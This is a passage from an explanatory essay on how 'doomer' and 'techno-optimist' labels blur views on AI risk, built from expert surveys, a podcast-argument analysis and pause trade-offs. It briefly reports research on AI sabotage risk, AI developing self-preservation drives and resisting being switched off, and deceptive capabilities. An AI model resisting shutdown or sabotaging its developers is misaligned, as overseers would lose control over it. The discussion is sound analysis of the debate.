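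In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who warn of existential risk are often told they belong to a cult or are retelling the Christian apocalypse, "usually as justification for dismissing our concerns without argument". He also noted that the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks people warning about existential risk have gone crazy, had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist, apparently without irony.

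Labels also make it risky to qualify a view. In a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, Bostrom spent about four fifths of the time on the dangers of AI. Near the end he said that the world should worry slightly more than it did, but that he had begun to fear it would eventually worry too much. One Twitter user wrote that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk", and another that he had "broken ranks". UnHerd titled the interview "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", though he had mentioned tyranny only as a possibility. People who heard about the interview second-hand could conclude that he had changed sides, or that he was gloomier than ever.

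Motives still matter sometimes. Amodei's warning that agents may soon be able to take over the internet is based partly on what he has seen inside his company. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust him, and his commercial interests are relevant to that decision. They are much less relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which investigators outside OpenAI could examine. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is therefore a stronger reason to be careful with Anthropic's forecasts than with its published evidence.

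### Do people exaggerate the distance between the camps?

People often think two sides are further apart than they are, a mistake that psychologists and political scientists call "false polarization". In studies of abortion and other disputes published in 1995, Robert Robinson, Dacher Keltner and colleagues found that partisans overestimated how much their opponents' views differed from their own.

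*The Perception Gap*, a 2019 report by the research group More in Common, found something similar in a survey of about 2,100 Americans. Democrats and Republicans each guessed that about 55 percent of the other party held extreme views, when the true figure was nearer 30 percent. People who followed the news most of the time made larger errors than those who followed it only now and then. This does not prove the news misled them, since people who already dislike the other party may follow politics more closely.

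In experiments published in 2016, Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra tested how news coverage of political division affects readers. People who read articles about a divided country thought the public was more polarized and disliked the other party more, but their own opinions on the issues became slightly more moderate. Stories about "doomers" and "boomers" could have the same effects on readers who have no strong view about AI, though the effects might be smaller because the AI camps are much newer and less well known than political parties.

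The names could easily encourage the mistake. People who hear "doomer" probably think of someone famous, such as Yudkowsky, and assume that everyone else given the name shares his near-certainty and his willingness to bomb data centres. Rob Bensinger objected to a similar error when he wrote, in reply to the fuss over Bostrom, that anyone hadn't "been paying attention" if they thought that those who worry about existential risk wanted humanity never to build AGI. His complaint doesn't show how common the error is. Researchers could measure that by asking accelerationists what share of people who support a pause would ban AGI for ever, and then asking the supporters whether they would.

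Some of the distance between the camps is real. Andreessen and Yudkowsky would still disagree about AI policy if they understood each other better. The research is about what people assume of a group's typical member, who is usually less extreme than its best-known spokesman.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the doomers often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

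Each experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

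The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

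One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

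This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But participants read only five headlines and answered soon afterwards. The critics also worry about what editors print and how legislators spend their time, both of which are limited in a way that an individual's concern is not. A parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has none left for biased hiring software, even if its members care about both.

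The experiments also bear on Huang's complaint to Stratechery that AI was becoming less popular in American polls and that doomers were frightening people with science fiction. If people mostly worry about jobs and misinformation, silencing the doomers would not make AI popular again. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. They were writing ten months before the warnings of September 2026, which spread far more widely than earlier ones.

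### What the labels are good for

Labels save time. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, said that people who try to "tease out all these nuances" forget that popular communication "is done in broad strokes". In his view, a speaker can't come across as a little scared of one thing and not another, because the audience hears only fear or optimism. Audiences have limited attention, even for careful speakers who dislike that fact. A voter with two minutes for AI policy will learn more from "she wants a pause and he doesn't" than from an explanation too long to finish.

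A shared name also helps people with an unusual opinion find one another, when they might otherwise never learn how many others hold it. Someone who wrote "e/acc" in a Twitter profile in 2022 could soon meet others who wanted faster AI, and Buterin's "d/acc" gave people working on vaccines and cryptography a reason to attend the same event. Transhumanists had organized under a shared name a generation earlier, with an association and a declaration.

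Some people enjoy the names their opponents gave them. The peak-oil forum had its "happy doomer", and the American podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, calls his programme *Doom Debates*. Accepting the word makes it less hurtful and lets Shapira get on with the argument instead of first discussing what to call him. It works less well for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, because she would have to explain that she is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

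## Which separate questions does one label run together?

Suppose a woman's opponents call her a doomer, and she wants to explain what she actually thinks. She would have to answer at least five questions:

- How powerful will AI become, and how soon?
- How likely is a catastrophe?
- How good would the best outcome be, and for whom?
- What should people do now?
- What mood is she in about it?

The labels "doomer" and "techno-optimist" each imply an answer to all of these questions. The answers constrain one another only slightly. For example, nobody can consistently expect AI to overpower humanity and also expect it to remain mediocre at office work. But many people in the debate hold combinations of views that neither label suggests.

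### Hubinger and Coxon

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger said that Coxon was right, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said the risk from present models is low. But he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

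Hubinger had earlier looked at the evidence on existing models as an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report put the risk that the company's models would act on their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at very low but "not fully negligible". His low figure for today's models and his high one for the next decade are consistent if AI changes a great deal in between. Someone who agreed with him about present models but expected progress to level off soon could put the chance of extinction near zero.

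Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger, but only Coxon left. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", while Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best. They seem to disagree about how far to trust the company, and perhaps about what one researcher can achieve inside it. A more accurate estimate of the chance of extinction would not settle either question.

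Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, are alarmed about AI but also have great hopes for it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), they recommend an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the team's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Even during this slowdown, the team imagines "economic growth roughly doubling every year", far more than most techno-optimists promise.

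### Hinton's temperament

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that people's moods explain much of their disagreement about how dangerous AI is. *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*, a collection of remarks from a May 2023 interview, gives his example. If people are asked how likely it is that someone in their family will fall seriously ill or be hit by a car, an optimist might say 5 percent and a pessimist might say it is bound to happen. The mildly depressed person will say about 40 percent, and Hinton thinks that person is usually right. He said he was scared because he is "mildly depressed" himself.

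Psychologists call this idea depressive realism, and the evidence for it is shaky. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that mildly depressed students were better than others at judging how much control they had over a light. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tried to replicate the result in 2022 and failed.

Temperament also can't explain why Hinton became frightened when he did. He was presumably no more cheerful when he joined Google in 2013. In the same interview he said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. One of his reasons was that copies of an AI model can share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. This is an argument about how powerful AI will become, and people can check it whatever their temperament.

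Mood is a poor guide to how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. People can be calm while thinking it likely, or frightened because they think it unlikely but too awful to risk. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of public estimates, sensibly doesn't infer a number from the strength of anyone's language. It separately quotes people who have never given a number.

### Three people who agree on 10 percent

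Imagine that Anna, Ben and Clara all think AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody if companies keep building it at the present pace. They also agree that if it goes well, it will prevent nearly all deaths from disease and old age. The world has about 8 billion people, and about 60 million die each year.

Anna counts only people who are alive now. She thinks a year's delay would let safety researchers cut the risk by half a percentage point, which would save 40 million lives on average. But 60 million people would die during that year, and AI would have had a 90 percent chance of saving them. The delay would therefore lose about 54 million lives, so Anna favours speed.

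Ben accepts all of Anna's figures but also counts everyone who might live in the future. If they could number a hundred times today's population, half a percentage point is worth about 4 billion lives, and the loss from waiting looks small by comparison.

This argument supports a long delay, but not the permanent ban Ben favours. If every year of research removed half a percentage point of risk, the danger would be gone after twenty years and companies could go ahead. To support a ban, he also has to believe, for instance, that research will stop helping long before then and that future generations could live very good lives without superintelligence. The MIRI leaders who thought never building AGI would be a historic catastrophe could care about future generations as much as Ben does and still reject his ban.

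Clara counts only the living, as Anna does, but she thinks the value of a pause depends on when it happens. Nobody yet knows what the first dangerous system will look like, so she thinks a year's pause now would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. That would save 16 million lives, far fewer than the 54 million that would be lost. A year's pause just before the first dangerous system, when researchers could study something very similar, might cut the risk by three percentage points and save 240 million lives. She opposes a pause today but wants governments to train inspectors, track computer chips and draft an agreement so that they can call a pause later.

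Her plan has an obvious weakness. Somebody has to recognise the right moment, and the companies and countries in the race have to stop just when they think they are about to win.

Some real proposals resemble Clara's. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI now, because AI could plausibly transform the world within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the same case on its website. Anthropic co-founder Clark described in his newsletter a statement in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help them pace progress.

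Anna, Ben and Clara would appear to agree in a survey that asked only for p(doom). Ben and Anna disagree mainly about whom to count, which no experiment can settle. Clara and Anna disagree about how useful safety research is at different times, and researchers could gather some evidence on that.

### Will AI transform society at all?

Fisher and Severini think people usually start by asking whether AGI would help or harm humanity, when they should first ask whether AI will transform society at all. They call those who expect it to "transformationalists" and contrast them with the sceptics. By this division, Andreessen and Yudkowsky are both transformationalists.

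*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a sceptical post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, calls the quarrel between the doomsters and the "abundance crowd" essentially "a sectarian disagreement". It uses "techno-optimist" for people who expect enormous changes soon, whether wonderful or catastrophic. By that definition Yudkowsky is a techno-optimist, which suggests that the usual labels matter little to someone who rejects what both sides assume.

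Fisher and Severini divide each side again, according to how much people claim to know about the distant future:

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman) | Transformation is likely but not guaranteed (Nick Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but they point to slower change (Theodore Modis) |

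Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming, even though nobody could yet predict how. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines, because the first to have them would gain so much. Bostrom was more careful, writing in 2009 that such a future depended on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither was certain.

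Modis supplied much of the historical data in which Kurzweil sees exponential growth, but Modis thinks it shows the steep middle of an S-curve, which will flatten as growth meets its limits. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the flattening will start. Neither method has a perfect record. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

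The strong sceptics avoid long-range forecasts. Acemoglu, an economist, limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years, and Boden, a philosopher, thought AGI faced too many obstacles for longer predictions to be worth much.

Yudkowsky and Soares are transformationalists, but not strong ones, because they think governments could still prevent superintelligence. Whether someone thinks superintelligence is inevitable strongly affects which policies they favour. If it is coming whatever anyone does, a ban is pointless and the best plan may be to build it first. Fisher and Severini warn that believing superintelligence is inevitable can help make it so, since companies and countries race partly because they expect their rivals to.

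They say that the dispute depends on whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether inventions will keep ahead of the bottlenecks that slow them. They may be right that none of these questions is open to scientific proof, but evidence still bears on them. For example, they cite a 2020 study which estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and economists can check whether AI reverses that decline. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that a model which learns from people will not do better than people at tasks with no clear measure of success. AI's mathematical results of 2026 show that his argument doesn't extend to all difficult work, but they don't refute it, because a proof has a clear measure of success in whether it is valid.

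### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will have effects comparable to those of electricity or the internet, but over decades. They treat improving AI methods, building products that use them, and people adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on speed. For example, electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much from it.

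AI products can also fail in ways that only show up in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

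Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to place in Fisher and Severini's division. They expect profound change, as transformationalists do, but they reject the idea that superintelligence is near and call the concept incoherent as it is usually described. They are probably closest to the weak sceptics, who mainly disagree about the rate of change. Yet in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny being AI sceptics and say they could be taken for sceptics only in the "Silicon Valley bubble". The forum post *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan has described AI systems to which a chief executive might hand over most big decisions, and doubts that "normal" is the right word for this.

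Their guide also says that a reader can accept their argument about the economy and reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), where he asks whether AI is normal. He agrees that it has affected jobs slowly so far, but he thinks its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that the two cases differ, because an employer has to reorganise a firm before AI makes it more productive, while an attacker can use a new capability at once. But they think restrictions on models would gain only a few months, and they would rather spend money on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospitals'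 computers.

People who disagree about AI's power can still agree about policy. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. All five still wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on AI systems controlling critical infrastructure by themselves.

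The agreement mostly covers measures that would have few downsides if AI turns out to be less powerful than some people fear. A treaty to delay superintelligence would have large downsides, and Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic interventions of this kind would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Forecasts of AI's power therefore matter more when the proposed policy has larger downsides.

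In the statement, all five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it was already solving famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that no breakthrough in capabilities should count against their view, because it is about how slowly society puts capabilities to use. This is a fair defence, though it makes the view hard to test. They have also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects this within two to ten years, and Hubinger says that self-improvement is speeding up.

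### The ethics critics

AI ethics researchers are often counted among the sceptics, but many of their complaints do not depend on any forecast. A hiring program can discriminate against people whether or not a later one becomes superintelligent. In May 2023 Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out after Timnit Gebru's departure, objected to the priorities in Hinton's warnings. Fortune (2023) quotes her as saying that he was skipping over discrimination, hateful language and other existing harms "to worry about something farther off".

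This puts her nearest to Fisher and Severini's strong sceptics, a group that includes people who think long-range predictions should get less attention than near ones. Others make a stronger claim about the technology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, treats both utopian hype and panic about rogue minds as products of the same "broken metaphors". Newport (2026) is about as doubtful of AI's power as anyone, but he is still concerned about the companies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI have no idea how to build a superintelligence, and criticises them for pursuing one anyway.

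The critics do not form one camp either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a well-known book against AI hype, before they began describing AI as "normal technology". Watters (2026) rejects that description too, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators.

### A map with two axes

Doom or Bloom's *How will AI change our future?* adds a second axis, "civilizational change", to its scale from doom to bloom. The names on the site seem to follow that scale, starting with Yudkowsky and ending near Andreessen. The sceptic Ed Zitron comes between Kokotajlo and Hinton. Emily Bender and Gebru come shortly after Hinton and just before several researchers who worry about extinction. At the hopeful end, Narayanan is two places from Altman.

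With only one axis, people who think AI is a bad product end up next to people who think it may kill everybody. The second axis can separate them, because Kokotajlo expects AI to remake civilisation and Zitron does not. This axis makes much the same distinction as Fisher and Severini's division, but as a scale instead of two sides.

Scott Alexander's position is more puzzling because he is further towards bloom than Barack Obama or Dario Amodei, although he puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. The site's makers do not explain beside the map how they placed anyone, but they may have weighed that danger against the very good future he expects if humanity survives. If so, a person who expects either extinction or paradise could be placed as far towards bloom as one who expects life to get slightly better, and the civilisational axis would separate them only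 by the size of the change.

The map also leaves out what people want done. Elon Musk and David Sacks are next to each other in the site's list, but in September 2026 Musk publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, while Sacks suggested the warnings were a psychological operation.

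## Do people's stated opinions fall into camps?

Nearly everyone on Doom or Bloom's map is a public figure, and a firm opinion helps people become well known in this debate. The map is therefore weak evidence of what the thousands of AI researchers, or everyone else, think.

If opinions fall into camps, surveys should find that answers cluster around two or more positions, with few people in between, and that a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to the others well. Either pattern can occur without the other. For example, researchers might split evenly over whether AGI is near, while those who think it is near agree about nothing else.

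### Guests on one podcast

Lex Fridman, an American computer scientist, interviews researchers, executives and writers at length on his podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what his guests said about AI's risks and effects in 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately identified each guest's conclusions and the reasons for them, and a third compared their results and produced a final version.

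Guests were rarely neutral about existential risk. Of their 209 conclusions on the subject, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral. That is a neutral share of 8 percent, compared with 15 percent on jobs and 34 percent on questions about human relationships, such as whether AI companions relieve loneliness.

Koçak and colleagues sorted the guests' premises into five kinds to find where the arguments diverge. They then used the models to compare every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. Within those pairs, they were used to find claims that could not both be true. Some of these disagreements would disappear if the two speakers settled another one first, and the rest are called "root" disagreements.

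| Kind of premise | What it concerns | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What leads to what | Many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | What is true now | People have always found countermeasures to new technologies | 19.0% | 38.6% |
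| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | What a word means | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" | 4.1% | 5.5% |

The last column matters because people can only disagree about things they mention. Guests talked about present facts most, but these caused only half as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest. Forecasts made up a tenth of the premises and caused a quarter of the root disagreements.

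One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. The second disagreement is over the fourth premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that developers would get no second attempt.

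The low share for values may be too low, because speakers often leave their values unsaid. The models had to infer 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises in the interviews and may have missed others. The share also depends on the topic. Whether AI will kill everyone is a question about what will happen, and hardly anybody wants it to. Values matter more when people ask what they should give up to avoid the danger, as Anna and Ben did. In the smaller set of conclusions about AI and relationships, about a third of the disagreements concerned values.

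Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models reported the guests faithfully. Sorting more than 12,000 root disagreements into five kinds takes more judgement, and the shares in the table would probably change if other models or people did it.

The guests are also an unusual group, because one man chose them, and he may be less likely to invite someone who says "I don't know, it could go either way." Even these guests divide less clearly than their conclusions do. Koçak and colleagues had to drop 40 pairs because the same person had supplied both the optimistic and the pessimistic conclusion. So at least a few guests gave reasons for both hope and fear, though some may have changed their minds between episodes.

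### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They contacted about 20,000 people in October 2023, offered payment, and got answers from 15 percent.

Participants in the survey were asked to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction.

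Most of the researchers (68 percent) were optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. About a third of all the researchers (48 percent of 68 percent) therefore expected things to go well but also saw at least a 5 percent chance of something as bad as extinction. Neither "techno-optimist" nor "doomer" describes both of those views.

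The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. Of the participants, 38 percent put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more. Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, using three wordings, and between 41 and 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. Researchers who give estimates that high are therefore either a minority or a slight majority, depending on how the question is worded.

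Opinions about speed did not split in two either. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 5 percent of respondents chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". Four fifths chose one of the three middle answers. Most of the others wanted much faster progress.

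Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. In a new survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023 only 35 percent chose a slower speed. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the 2023 question was about what would make respondents hopeful rather than what they favoured. Grace repeated her survey in 2024, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of her methods, she described the results as "coming soon".

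Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said many of the survey's questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Critics also pointed out that some of the funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism.

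Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans had a median answer of 5 percent, the same as everyone else.

Someone who has hardly considered a question and writes "5 percent" may just be choosing a small round number. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events.

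The forecasts of dates have similar problems. Participants gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but in all occupations only by 2116, although the two would seem to arrive at about the same time. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI had solved several such problems by 2026. So the survey is a poor guide to when things will happen or how likely extinction is. It is a better guide to how opinions are spread, though if many people write "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely", there are fewer worried optimists than there appear to be.

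### Can 3 percent and 5 percent both be right?

Another large survey seems to suggest the opposite. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Only 3.4 percent of the written answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

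But the questions in the two surveys were different. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. Similarly, nearly all parents would want their child's school to have fire exits, though few would name fire as their greatest worry about the school.

The surveys largely agree where they overlap. Grace and colleagues, whose survey critics called alarmist, also asked some participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These participants, too, put misinformation ahead of rogue AI. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh when the researchers ranked the scenarios by extreme concern.

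The 3 percent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and put another 4 percent of the answers under "alignment and control", 2 percent under "advanced AI" and 1 percent under "disempowerment". Combining these with existential risk would give about 10 percent, or a little less because one answer could belong to several categories. The combined category would be roughly as large as malicious use, the largest category, but malicious use and misuse combined would be much larger.

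O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking for probabilities of extinction, which they say hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's response rate was only 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey, while 4 percent matches the number whose answers they analysed. Either way, more than nine in ten of the people they wrote to are missing from the results. They offered no payment, so people with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

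It is odd to think there is a 5 percent chance that humanity will die out or lose control of its future and yet worry more about deepfakes. People may worry about what is happening now and leave long-term risks to others. They may also write "5 percent" for anything they cannot rule out. Dietterich suspects roughly this when he says that most participants in such surveys are not doing a careful risk analysis. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people both questions and have them explain their answers.

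### Two clusters of beliefs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports something more like camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

He found that the statements people agreed with tended to fall into two groups. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch a system off. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. He concludes that AI experts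 "cluster into two viewpoints".

The statements seem to cluster, but this does not mean that people fall into separate camps. Taller people tend to weigh more, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Most are near the middle on both, and many are tall and thin.

The strength of the links matters too. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0, knowing one answer doesn't help you predict the other, and at 1 you can predict it exactly. Suppose two beliefs correlate at exactly 0.25, the answers follow a bell curve, and you divide people into a higher and a lower half on each belief. Then 58 percent of them will be in the same half both times, compared with 50 percent if the beliefs were unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the 58 percent to 67, so if you guessed people's half on one belief from their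 half on the other, you would still be wrong about a third of them.

Field's own figures show that some people agree with statements from both clusters. Before reading anything about AI safety, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (a "tool" cluster statement), and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (an "agent" cluster statement). These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

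The spread of the answers also rules out an even split between the extremes. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 2 if half the participants had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers. For Field's nine statements, it ranges from 1.03 to 1.32. The participants might still form two milder camps, one that mostly agrees and one that mostly disagrees, but the averages and correlations cannot show whether they do.

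The AI safety researchers do seem to be one distinct group in the sample. They were only about 9 percent of the participants, fewer than a dozen people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. They also gave unusual answers to other statements, which strengthens the correlations for the whole sample. The difference between them and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the statement about overstated risks and the one about switching AI off.

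Familiarity with safety research also varied by cluster. Sixty-three percent of all participants had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. The least concerned participants knew the least about such ideas. They might worry more if they read the arguments, or they might have skipped them because they already thought they were far-fetched.

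### A panel that aimed for consensus

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safety measures, five risks would stay above 10 percent.

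The panel counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, a threshold much lower than extinction. These high figures therefore don't necessarily make the panelists doomers. Someone could expect a cyberattack that causes 100 billion dollars in losses and still think AI will do far more good than harm.

The results weaken the idea that people worry about either present harms or future disasters, but not both. The panel's five most severe risks included false information and the concentration of power as well as dangerous capabilities. But the published figures are averages, and two groups with opposite priorities could produce the same averages. The method also encourages panelists to move closer together, so it is badly suited to measuring how far apart they were at the start.

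### The public

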